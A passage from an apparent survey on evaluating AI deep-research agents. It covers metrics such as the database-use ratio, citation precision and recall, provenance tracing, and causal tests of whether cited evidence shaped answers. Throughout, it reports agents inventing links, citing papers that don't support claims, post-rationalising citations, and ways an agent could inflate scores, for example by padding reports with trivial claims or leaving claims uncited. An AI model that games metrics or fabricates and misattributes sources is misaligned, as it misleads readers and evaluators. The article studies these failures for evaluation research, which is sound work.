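Recent splitters rarely distort what a text says. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a hand check of 410 claims found one factual error and three omissions, though 13 claims didn't make sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, had problems in 11 of 120 text segments, and fixing them changed the average score by only 0.006. But even a faithful splitter can divide the same sentence into two claims or four.

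An agent could also raise its database-use ratio without learning anything more from the data, for example by listing many monthly death counts. Similarly, *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score for factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. The ratio also gives every claim the same weight, so a report's main conclusion counts no more than a claim about the number of riots in a small province. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that take importance into account, but they measure factual errors rather than where claims come from.

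### A higher ratio with a worse report

Liu and colleagues removed parts of DataSTORM and ran it again on 10 of the 20 topics:

| Version | Database-use ratio | Match with expert article | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DataSTORM | 67.8% | 62.3% | 51.0 |
| Without a thesis | 71.9% | 48.8% | 48.6 |
| Without summary statistics | 70.9% | 56.9% | 50.1 |

Both cuts raised the ratio and made the reports worse on the other two measures. Cutting the thesis probably raised the ratio because an argument needs context. A report arguing that a peace policy backfired has to describe the policy and the negotiations, which ACLED's event table doesn't cover. Without an argument to make, the agent may just list what it found in the table.

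The result for summary statistics is harder to explain, because the statistics come from the database and one might expect removing them to lower the ratio. But a change of three or four points over ten topics could easily be chance, especially since the splitter and the judge make errors. The 13.5-point drop in the match score is more convincing. These results give no reason to treat a higher ratio as a sign of a better report.

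The ratio also doesn't measure whether the database claims in a report are consistent with each other. Without the module that compares queries, two queries defined political violence by different columns, so the term covered different sets of events, but the numbers from both could still count as database use. When GPT-5 scored the queries for consistency, the average was 0.406 without the module and 0.549 with it.

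A high ratio also doesn't rule out selective use of the data. Once DataSTORM has a thesis, its planner prioritizes questions that help "build, test, or refine" it. Liu and colleagues had a model classify 342 pieces of evidence from the final reports by how they related to the initial thesis. The model classified 267 as supporting the thesis, 59 as qualifying it, 13 as mixed and 3 as refuting it. Liu and colleagues take the 75 pieces that weren't purely supportive as a sign that refining the thesis reduces confirmation bias. That may be true, but there could also be so few refutations because the planner seldom looked for evidence against its thesis. The count can't be used to decide between these explanations because it leaves out the questions that the planner never asked.

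### What share would be right?

The 20 topics need quite different amounts of data. One prompt is about shelling and airstrikes in Sudan in August and September 2024, and an agent could answer most of it from the events table. Another is about Georgia's upcoming election. ACLED records protests and political violence, but an analysis of an election also needs information on parties, polls and laws. A ratio of 66% might therefore be too low for the Sudan report but too high for the Georgia one.

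The expert articles could suggest a target. If the same judge labelled the experts' claims, we would at least know what mix of data and context they chose for each topic, but Liu and colleagues don't report that figure.

*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) uses questions that need both sources instead of counting the share of claims that come from each. A typical question might ask whether a port strike affects the main factory of a company's largest battery supplier. The agent has to find the supplier in the database and then look up the strike on the web. To confirm that each question needed both tools, the researchers had an agent try it once with only web search and once with only SQL. They discarded any question it could answer with one tool alone, which left 380.

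On the 120 hardest questions, GPT-5 answered 54% correctly at least once in eight attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average success rate, at 28%. Stronger models have come out since. Some of the tested agents found the right company in the database but then ran a general web search that wasn't tied to that company. In the battery example, an agent that did this might return a news story about a strike at a different manufacturer. The answer would be wrong even if half of its claims came from the database.

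An evaluator could apply this idea to open-ended reports by deciding beforehand which claims should come from the database, such as all counts and trends, and calculating the ratio for only those claims. The target would then be 100%, however much background the topic needed.

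## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

A claim about peace talks can't come from a table of violent events, so an agent has to get it elsewhere, usually from a web page that it then cites. The database-use ratio only records that such a claim didn't come from the database. An evaluator has to open the cited page to check whether it supports the claim.

Most of this work builds on Attributable to Identified Sources, the standard behind Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test. The standard also requires the system to point to particular passages. A claim that repeats an error from an unreliable page still passes, so Rashkin and colleagues suggest rating source quality separately.

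### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) turned this standard into two scores. Citation recall is the share of a report's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Every statement about the world counts towards recall, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic", because readers may not know which statements they can safely accept without checking.

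Suppose an agent adds some background to its report on the six violent events:

| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Peace talks collapsed on 20 March | A | Yes |
| The army launched an offensive on 28 March | B | Yes |
| The offensive caused the rise in deaths | None | |
| Most of the dead were civilians | None | |
| Ten thousand people fled the region | None | |

Both citations are good, so precision is 2/2, or 100%. But only two of the five claims have support, so recall is 40%.

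Recall can also be high while precision is low. Suppose page C is a long history of the war that confirms all five claims, and the agent cites A, B and C after every claim. Recall is now 100%. Of the 15 citations, seven support their claim (five to C, one to A and one to B), so precision is 47%. A reader checking the report would waste a lot of time on pages A and B.

Liu, Zhang and Liang had 34 people evaluate how four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, answered 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

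In the same year, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the scoring for their benchmark, ALCE. They replaced the human readers with an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Let *φ*(*C*, *s*) be 1 if the passages *C*, read together, imply the statement *s*, and 0 if they don't or if there are no passages. For a report with *n* statements,

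$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(C_i, s_i)$$

where *C*ᵢ is the set of passages cited for statement *s*ᵢ. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can manage without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i\setminus\{c\},\, s_i)=1$$

Precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a fully supported statement. A citation can count even if it supports only part of the statement. If a sentence reports both the offensive and the collapse of the talks, neither page A nor page B supports all of it, but removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported, so both count.

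An agent can get nearly perfect scores on both measures by copying a passage and citing it, but ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. When Gao and colleagues copied a whole passage, the answer was unnaturally long and scored low on fluency. When they copied only the first two sentences, the answer covered too little to score well on correctness.

### From a report to a score

Most current evaluations split the report into claims, pair each claim with its citations, fetch the cited pages, and have a judge decide whether the pages support the claim. The choices made at each step can change the score a lot.

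Both 2023 studies scored whole sentences, so a sentence with two claims would fail if the cited page confirmed only one. The 2025 survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* describes later methods that split sentences into atomic claims and use general language models instead of entailment models to judge them.

Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph, which makes it unclear which sentences the citation covers. Liu, Zhang and Liang paired a sentence only with the citations inside it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence, precision is 100% under the first rule because the only pair is correct. The second rule produces four pairs, of which one is correct, so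 the score is 25%.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to identify the earlier sentences that each claim depends on, then assigns the claim their citations, even if they are several sections back. This is closer to how people read, but harder. In the paper's tests, GPT-5-mini found about 92% of the claims in a report, but its F1 for sorting them into six types, such as "cited here" or "cited elsewhere", was 69%. People also need instructions for this task. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) includes a warning in its annotator guidelines that each of an agent's research notes has its own source numbering, so the third source in one note may not be the third source in another.

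Evaluators often can't retrieve the pages an agent cites. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues), an audit of commercial search and research agents, couldn't retrieve about 15% of the pages and left them out of the scores that depend on their content. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) at first counted temporary refusals from a busy server as missing papers, which inflated its count of invented references more than tenfold. A page may also have changed since the agent read it. An evaluator who has the agent's trace can avoid that problem by using the text the agent received.

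The judge then compares the claim with the page. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs the judge to give two verdicts, one on whether the cited page supports the claim and one on whether all the available evidence does. If page B doesn't mention 28 March but another page confirms the date, the judge should reject the citation but accept the date. The judge can also answer that the support is partial, or that the evaluator couldn't obtain the material, which is different from finding a contradiction. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) similarly separates what an agent's trace supports from what an auditor can verify.

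Judges do fairly well under test conditions. Han and colleagues' best setup reached an F1 of 91.6%, which fell to 87.3% when they cut costs by showing the judge only selected excerpts of each page. On live web pages, the DeepTRACE judge's verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators over 100 checks, which is enough to find large differences between agents but not small ones.

### Links that lead nowhere

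A dead link may once have led to a real page, or the model may have made it up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguished the two cases using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

Rao and colleagues tested links from ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems on 100 research questions. They counted a link as invented if it failed and the web archive had no copy of the page. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% counted as invented. For four of OpenAI's models, every failed link counted as invented. They describe the invention rates as lower bounds, but that seems too strong, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented.

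They also report that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that do a simple search. But the comparison includes only two deep research agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, which is lower than the average for simple search. The combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent because it supplied nearly three quarters of the links.

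This failure is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that checks links, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. But they also class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which conflicts with that figure, so its true rate may be closer to 2%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links the tool had already rejected.

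### Real links to the wrong work

A citation's link can work even when the source doesn't support the claim. In one of Jeong's examples, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and gave an identifier from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

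Jeong had three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1) research unsolved biomedical questions using ten databases. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations were to papers or trials that didn't exist. A judge read the title and abstract of each real source and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partially supported it, and 15.9% didn't support it.

With Claude Opus 4.7 as a second judge, the unsupported share was 10.6%, and both judges ranked the three models in the same order. Agreement with people was weaker, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 in one comparison and 0.51 in another in a small check by non-experts. The people also flagged fewer citations than the judges did, so the true rate could be below 10%. Reading only abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the unsupported share, since a check of 149 citations against full texts gave 16.1%.

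Jeong calls all of these "wrong-paper" citations, but some may be to papers on the right topic that don't contain the claim. *BizSage* (2026) checked whether the cited works were on topic. In twenty literature surveys by an agent called InternAgent-1.5, only five citations were to works that didn't exist, but about 40% of the citations to real works were to papers from unrelated fields.

Comparing an agent's citations with a reference list might not catch these errors, because the list may contain them too. Jeong also had a model write reference answers, and about 74% of the papers cited in those answers didn't support the claims.

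### Relevant pages that don't state the claim

Someone who clicks on a citation and finds a page about the right subject may well stop there. Onweller and colleagues measured how often that would be a mistake. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and scored every pair of a sentence and a cited page on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. These are some of the results:

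| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy and report that it ranged from 39% to 77% for the leading models. The name is misleading because the column measures whether the cited page supports a statement. A true statement scores zero if the page doesn't contain it, so GPT-5 Mini's score of 39% doesn't mean that 61% of its sentences were false.

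The scores also depend on the rule that a citation covers the uncited sentences before it. Some of those sentences may be the model's own commentary rather than claims taken from the cited page, so this rule probably produces lower scores than one that covers only the sentence containing the citation.

They then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
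|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. (The abstract's "approximately 42%" is the average of these two drops, in percentage points.) The links still worked and the pages were still relevant at least 92% of the time.

Onweller and colleagues think that the models get overloaded and mix up facts from different pages. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. An agent that has searched more may write longer passages between citations, and the study's pairing rule would then match more sentences to pages that were never meant to support them. The agent may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The scores at two tool calls are uncertain too, because an agent that makes so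 few calls can't cite many pages. A score of 78.6% could be 11 correct pairs out of 14, and the paper doesn't give the counts. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell only 16.5 points between 10 and 150 calls, so the effect of extra searching may vary a lot between models.

### Claims with no citation

An uncited claim can't lower citation precision, so an agent could keep its score high by citing sources only where they clearly support a claim. DeepTRACE accounts for uncited claims by building two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the agent lists. One grid marks the sources each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that support it, cited or not.

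Citation accuracy is the number of correct citations divided by all citations, much like precision. Citation thoroughness is the number of correct citations divided by all the marks in the support grid. It can differ greatly from recall because claims that no source supports have no marks in the grid. In the example with five claims and pages A and B, the grid has two marks and the agent cited both, so thoroughness is 100% although recall is 40%. A third score, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, does count the unsupported claims and is 3/5 in the example.

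Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to commercial systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions and the rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The deep research agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Statements with no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
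| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 53.6% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but GPT-5's ordinary web search, which isn't in the table above, scored only 31.4%. Gemini's score is 40.3% in the paper's text and 50.3% in its own table.

The right-hand column needs more caution. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58% of those citations were correct, a typical answer had three or four statements with a supporting source, unless several citations went to the same statement. But the table implies that an answer had about seven relevant statements and that almost none of those had support. Perhaps most of the correct citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or perhaps the averages cover different sets of answers. In three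 of the settings, including GPT-5 Deep Research, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements also add up to exactly 100%, which the definitions don't require. Some of these figures may be mislabelled.

Han and colleagues' method of inheriting citations helps with claims that have a source elsewhere in the report. But it sends only claims with an identifiable source to the judge, so it would leave out a claim like "Most of the dead were civilians." An evaluator would still need to count such claims separately.

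### Mistakes made before the writing starts

A bad citation in the final report doesn't show where the agent went wrong. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the visible steps of six agents, including their plans, the pages they retrieved and their intermediate summaries. If a cited page doesn't support a claim, their checker searches everything else the agent retrieved. If another page supports the claim, the agent has misattributed it. If none does, they call the claim a fabrication, though it could be a true fact from the model's memory.

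The distinction between fabricated and misattributed claims matters because a misattributed claim needs only a new citation. Fabrications ranged from 9.8% of claims for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. Misattributions ranged from 7.5% for OpenAI's agent to 21.4% for an open-source Salesforce agent, which had one of the lowest fabrication rates.

Other mistakes would not affect a citation score. An agent asked to find full-time jobs might ignore "full-time" and return an accurate, well-cited list of part-time ones. Salesforce's agent neglected 28.5% of the restrictions in users' requests, compared with 4.2% for OpenAI's. Agents also left relevant evidence unused. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups. In that quarter, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones, so they are more likely to leave out a finding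 that appears on only a page or two than one that many pages repeat.

Early mistakes can also lead to later ones. If an agent wrongly concludes that the offensive began in February, it may search for casualties in the wrong month and then accurately cite the pages it finds. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, over 57% of the errors that appeared to lead to later errors came in the first third of the process. Zhan and colleagues inferred these connections from the content of the claims and plans, which doesn't prove that one error caused another. Planned steps that rested on an earlier error were rare, at no more than 1.8% for any agent.

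These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has only 100 questions. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 to have no answer.

### What a perfect score would leave open

If an agent scored 100% for both citation precision and recall, a reader could verify every claim from the page cited for it. But the agent might still have written the claims from the model's memory and looked for matching pages afterwards, which is called post-rationalisation.

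Gao and colleagues tested adding citations after an answer was written. ChatGPT answered questions without seeing any documents, and a search system then attached the closest match from 100 Wikipedia passages to each statement. The answers were nearly as correct as when ChatGPT had read five passages first (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Citations added afterwards were therefore often easy to spot in 2023, because they didn't support the statements. The cause was poor matching, though, and a current agent can keep searching the whole web until it finds a page that supports its claim.

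Choosing among several answers can also raise the score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. This raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, but correctness stayed about the same, and the model used the passages exactly as before.

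## Tracing a number back through the query to the rows

An evaluator can check a claim that cites a web page by finding a passage that states it, but most claims from a database aren't stated in any row. No row of the events table records that 20 people died in the North in April, because the agent's query produced that total by adding 12 and 8. To check the claim, an evaluator has to trace it back to the result table, then to the query, and then to the rows.

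The evaluator could read the whole table when it had six rows, but real databases are too big for that. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) collects claims about 80 databases, and the average claim comes with 4.6 million records. As text, that is hundreds of times more than most language models can read at once. A person or model checking such a claim has to run queries too, and can make the same mistakes as the agent.

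### Where, why and how

Database researchers studied this problem before AI research agents existed. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether a result exists, from where-provenance, the locations the query extracted the result from. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added how-provenance, which records how the query combined the rows.

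Where-provenance traces values that a query copies, not values that it constructs, as Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan explain in *Provenance in Databases* (2009). If an agent looks up the deadliest event, the query returns e3 and copies the number 12 from that row's deaths cell. A reader can check the 12 almost like a quotation, but needs the other rows to confirm that it is the largest. The North's total of 20 can't be traced to a cell in this way because the query constructs it.

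Why-provenance lists witnesses, which are sets of input rows that are each enough to put a given row in the result. Suppose a query lists every region that had an event in March. The North has two witnesses, {e1} and {e2}, because either row alone would put it on the list. But its March total of 10 needs both rows, so knowing why the North appears in a result doesn't explain the number next to it.

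How-provenance is a formula in which + means "or" and multiplication means "together with". Suppose a query pairs March events with April events to find regions that had both. The North's formula is

$$(e_1+e_2)\cdot(e_3+e_4) = e_1e_3+e_1e_4+e_2e_3+e_2e_4$$

The North can get on this list in four ways. Setting a symbol to 0 deletes its row. If e1 is a false report, two of the four products remain and the North stays on the list. If e2 is also false, the formula becomes 0 and the North drops off the list.

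Green and colleagues give an example in which a list of contributing rows is not enough. Two results both draw on source rows *r* and *s*, but the query can also derive the first from *r* alone and the second from *s* alone. If *r* is unreliable, only the formulas show that the second result can still be derived without it.

Their method covers queries that select, join and merge rows, but not totals. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, extended it by attaching each row's symbol to the value that the row contributes:

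$$\text{March} = e_1\otimes 4 + e_2\otimes 6, \qquad \text{April} = e_3\otimes 12 + e_4\otimes 8$$

The sign ⊗ pairs a row with its value. With every symbol set to 1, March's total is 10 and April's is 20. Setting e3 to 0 deletes that event and reduces April's total to 8. Setting e1 to 2 raises March's total to 14, which is what the agent would get if a faulty join counted that event twice. The formula has one term per row, whereas listing the totals for every possible set of deletions would take over a million entries for 20 rows.

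*ProvSQL* (2025) describes a system that automatically rewrites queries so that their results carry these annotations, including for counts and sums. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) covers queries that filter on a total, such as a search for regions with more than 15 deaths. Software can therefore trace a result table back to its rows exactly, without a language model. But the trace depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same answer can have different provenance, so an evaluator shouldn't mark an agent down just because its provenance record differs from a reference.

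### A faithful number from the wrong query

An agent can run the right query and misread the result, as when it saw 5 deaths in each month in the South and reported a fall. It can also read a result correctly after running a query that doesn't answer the question. Suppose it wants the trend in the North but leaves out the region:

```
SELECT month, SUM(deaths)
FROM events
GROUP BY month;
```

The result is 15 for March and 25 for April. If the agent reports that deaths in the North rose by 67%, its arithmetic is right and its number matches the result table. A judge that saw only the claim and the table might well accept it, because the table has no region column to check it against. The error is visible in the provenance, where March's total is now e1⊗4 + e2⊗6 + e5⊗5, and e5 happened in the South.

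Provenance is less help when a query misses rows. Suppose someone had typed e4's region as "north", and the query looked for "North" in a case-sensitive database. April's total would be 12, and its provenance would list only e3. That provenance would be accurate, but nothing in it would point to e4.

| Rows in the query | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events in the North | 10 | 20 | Doubled |
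| All events in both regions | 15 | 25 | Up 67% |
| Events in the North except e4 | 10 | 12 | Up 20% |

In *DataSTORM*, Liu and colleagues checked 50 numbers by hand for both kinds of error. They drew the numbers at random from 18 reports, and one researcher inspected the query, the result table and the supporting rows for each.

| Check | Correct | Unsure | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number reflect the result table? | 86% | 4% | 10% |
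| Does the query answer the question? | 94% | 6% | 0% |

In this sample, the agent made more errors in reporting results than in querying the data. Five of the 50 numbers didn't match their tables, even though DataSTORM checks cited sentences before it finishes a report. The check may have missed some of these errors, and the system may have introduced others afterwards, when it revised and polished the text. Between 40 and 43 claims had no problem in either the query or the reporting, depending on how many had problems in both.

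The sample is small, so the true rate of unfaithful numbers could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, and the true rate of wrong queries could be several percent even though none were found in 50. The person checking was also one of the system's developers.

A false claim may also pass the second check. DataSTORM's planner writes a question, and its database agent writes SQL to answer it. If the planner had asked how deaths changed overall, the query that returns 15 and 25 would be correct. If the report then attributed the 67% rise to the North, its claim would be false even though the number was faithful to the query result. To catch this, the checker has to compare the query with the wording of the claim as well as with the planner's question.

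Query errors are much more common on harder data. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave agents 104 questions about data spread over several databases, with mismatched identifiers and facts buried in free text. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57% of its answers correct, though stronger models have come out since. A GPT-5 judge attributed 31% of the agents' wrong answers to a bad plan, 57% to faulty execution of a good plan, and 11% to using the wrong data. A second judge put bad plans at 42% and faulty execution at 44%, so the split between those two is uncertain. Both judges found that agents usually picked the right data. In one case, an agent identified male patients by searching for "MALE", which also matches "FEMALE", so an agent could report the resulting count accurately and still be wrong.

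The two studies don't really conflict. Ma and colleagues deliberately made their data messy and set the questions themselves. DataSTORM is designed for clean data and generates its own questions, and the hand check covered only findings included in a report.

### Comparing numbers from different queries

Two correct queries can produce a false comparison. Suppose one query returns 10 deaths in the North in March, and another returns 25 deaths in both regions in April. If the agent compares the two counts, deaths appear to have risen by a factor of 2.5. Checking each query against its own question would not reveal the mismatch in regions.

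DataSTORM's query-consistency module is supposed to prevent this. To measure whether it works, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the database questions behind a report, with their SQL and a preview of each result. GPT-5 grouped the queries that referred to the same thing, such as the same armed group or the same period, and judged whether their filters were equivalent. The score is the share of groups that are consistent, calculated separately for six aspects of the queries and then averaged. These are the results on ten topics:

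| What the queries should agree on | With the module | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base population | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Event category | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Actors | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Method of counting | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Geography | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Time period | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.549 | 0.406 |

About half of the improvement comes from the base population, for example whether every query behind a claim about Sudan filters for Sudan. The event category includes the conflicting definitions of "political violence". One query used ACLED's own label in the `disorder_type` column, while the other selected battles, explosions and other event types from the `event_type` column.

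The module helps, but many inconsistencies remain, especially in how queries match actors. The score also treats all inconsistencies alike, even those that barely change the numbers. In one example, some queries stopped at 31 December 2024 and another had no end date. Since the data ends on 2 January 2025, the open-ended query could have added only two days of events. And if a report has no queries to compare on some aspect, it scores 1.0 for that aspect, so an agent could score well by running very few queries.

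### Checking a claim with a new query

If a report doesn't include its queries, a checker has to work out which query would test each claim. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a program that does this for articles about data. One article contained the phrase "four previous lifetime bans", referring to American football. AggChecker turns this into a query that counts the players with an indefinite suspension, runs it, and checks whether the result rounds to four.

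Finding the right query is the hard part. AggChecker tries tens of thousands of candidates and ranks them by how well they fit the words of the claim and the rest of the article. It also favours queries that return the claimed number, on the assumption that most published claims are true.

It is reasonable for a checker to prefer queries whose results match the claim, but this can hide errors. For example, an agent might falsely claim that 10 people died in the South in March. The right query returns 5, but a query that leaves out the month returns 10. The checker might choose the second query and approve the claim.

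Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims from 53 articles and found that 12% of the claims were wrong. Without the preference for matching results, AggChecker caught 94% of the wrong claims, but only 13% of the claims it flagged were wrong. With the preference, it caught only 71% of the wrong claims, but 33% of the claims it flagged were wrong. Further improvements raised the 33% to 36%, so most flags were still false alarms. Jo and colleagues intended a person to review the flags. In their small user study, people checked claims about six times faster with AggChecker than by writing their own SQL.

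When an agent cites its queries, the checker can skip most of this guesswork. Writing a new query is still a useful check, because rerunning the agent's query would repeat any mistake in it.

Language models have made it easier to write those queries, but they can't remove ambiguity from the claim. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a team of agents that explores unfamiliar databases and returns a verdict together with its SQL. The researchers tested it on a news report that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% in the summer of 2025. Thucy treated "downtown" as a few named neighbourhoods and rated the claim inaccurate. The researchers then traced the story to its source, which was about the police's M sector. When they gave Thucy that wording, it found that violent crimes had fallen from 105 to 67, or 36%, and verified the claim.

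Because Thucy returns its SQL, Theologitis and Suciu could also see a flaw in the first verdict. About half of the records had no neighbourhood listed, so the query had silently left them out. They then defined downtown by distance from the central library. Within 0.5 km, violent crime rose from 30 incidents to 37, but within 0.7 km it fell from 112 to 87. Each of these queries is a reasonable test of the headline, and we can't tell from the data which one the journalist meant.

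Thucy judged 94.3% of claims correctly on a standard benchmark, but that benchmark uses small tables from Wikipedia. On *ClaimDB*'s large databases, more than half of the 30 models that Theologitis and colleagues tested were right less than 55% of the time. The models also had trouble recognising when the database didn't contain enough information to judge a claim.

### Claims that no query returns

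Nearly half of the claims in *ClaimDB* are of that last kind. Some are about things the database doesn't record, such as homeschooling when the database covers California schools. Others are value judgements or claims about what would have happened in different circumstances.

The claim that a spring offensive caused the rise in deaths has two of these problems. The events table doesn't record offensives. The claim also implies that fewer people would have died without the offensive, which no row can show. Why-provenance doesn't help, because it only explains why a row appears in a query's result.

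Queries can sometimes narrow down an explanation. The North had two events in each month, and the average number of deaths per event rose from 5 to 10. An agent could correctly report that deaths doubled because events became deadlier, not more frequent. This arithmetic rules out explanations that depend on a larger number of events, but it doesn't establish that an offensive was responsible.

A synthesis has a similar gap between its numbers and its conclusion. To conclude that a peace policy reduced violence while armed groups grew stronger, an agent might combine several counts with a view about what makes an armed group strong. An evaluator can trace each count to its rows, but still has to judge whether the counts justify the conclusion. Ma and colleagues excluded questions such as "why are my sales going down?" from their benchmark because such questions have no single stable answer.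 This makes automatic scoring easier, but it leaves out the questions that clients often most want answered.

### What a complete trace records

Database provenance covers the path from the rows to the result table. An agent's report also depends on web pages, earlier notes and the model's reasoning, so researchers have proposed broader records. In their survey, Wang and colleagues define execution provenance as a graph of an agent's run. Its nodes are the steps the agent took, such as running a query, and the things it used or produced, such as result tables and claims. Each link between nodes has a type. In the events example, one link would connect the query to its result table, and another would record that the table supports the claim about the North.

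They define evidence tracing as a narrower view of the same graph. It keeps the links for support, contradiction and the source of a claim's content, and drops those that only record how the run unfolded. If content from a result could have reached a claim but nobody has recorded whether the result supports the claim, the view adds a "candidate" link, which a checker still has to examine.

Some links in the trace are more trustworthy than others, because database software can log a query and its result as they happen, but the model usually selects which query to cite for a sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore want records to show how each link was made and how well the trace is protected against later changes. Few of the 71 works they reviewed report any protection against tampering, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the complete chain. They found these works by following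 citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

Even a complete and unaltered trace can't show what a claim depended on. One agent might remember news of heavy fighting in the North and query the table to confirm it, while another runs the same query out of curiosity. Both would report that deaths doubled, and their traces could be identical.

The same uncertainty affects which questions an agent asks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSTORM's planner inherits its language model's biases when it proposes hypotheses. They logged 40 cases where the system reconsidered a report's thesis. It sharpened the thesis in 34 and changed direction in only three, but the log doesn't show whether biased questions were the reason.

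Rerunning the agent on altered data can reveal more than the trace does, and an evaluator can use provenance to predict what the agent should then report. For instance, if e3 were removed, the reported number of deaths in the North should fall from 10 to 8.

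## Testing whether the cited evidence influenced the answer

Most researchers who have altered a source to see whether the answer changes have used text passages, not tables. Typically, a search system finds a few passages, and a language model uses them to answer a question, with citations.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Citation precision measures only whether the document supports the statement.

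In the full version of the example about the capital of Germany, the model has one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that says Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model cites the nightlife document for "Berlin", the citation fails the second condition, and a careful reader will notice. If it cites the document that names the capital, only the third condition is in doubt, and a reader can't tell from the output whether it is met.

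Wallat and colleagues suggest two tests. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or base it on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

In the first test, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the document when it was available. The model might have read "Berlin" in the document, then answered "Berlin" from memory once the document was gone. The unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the document.

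### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues built an experiment around the second test:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The evaluator copies a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage among its sources.
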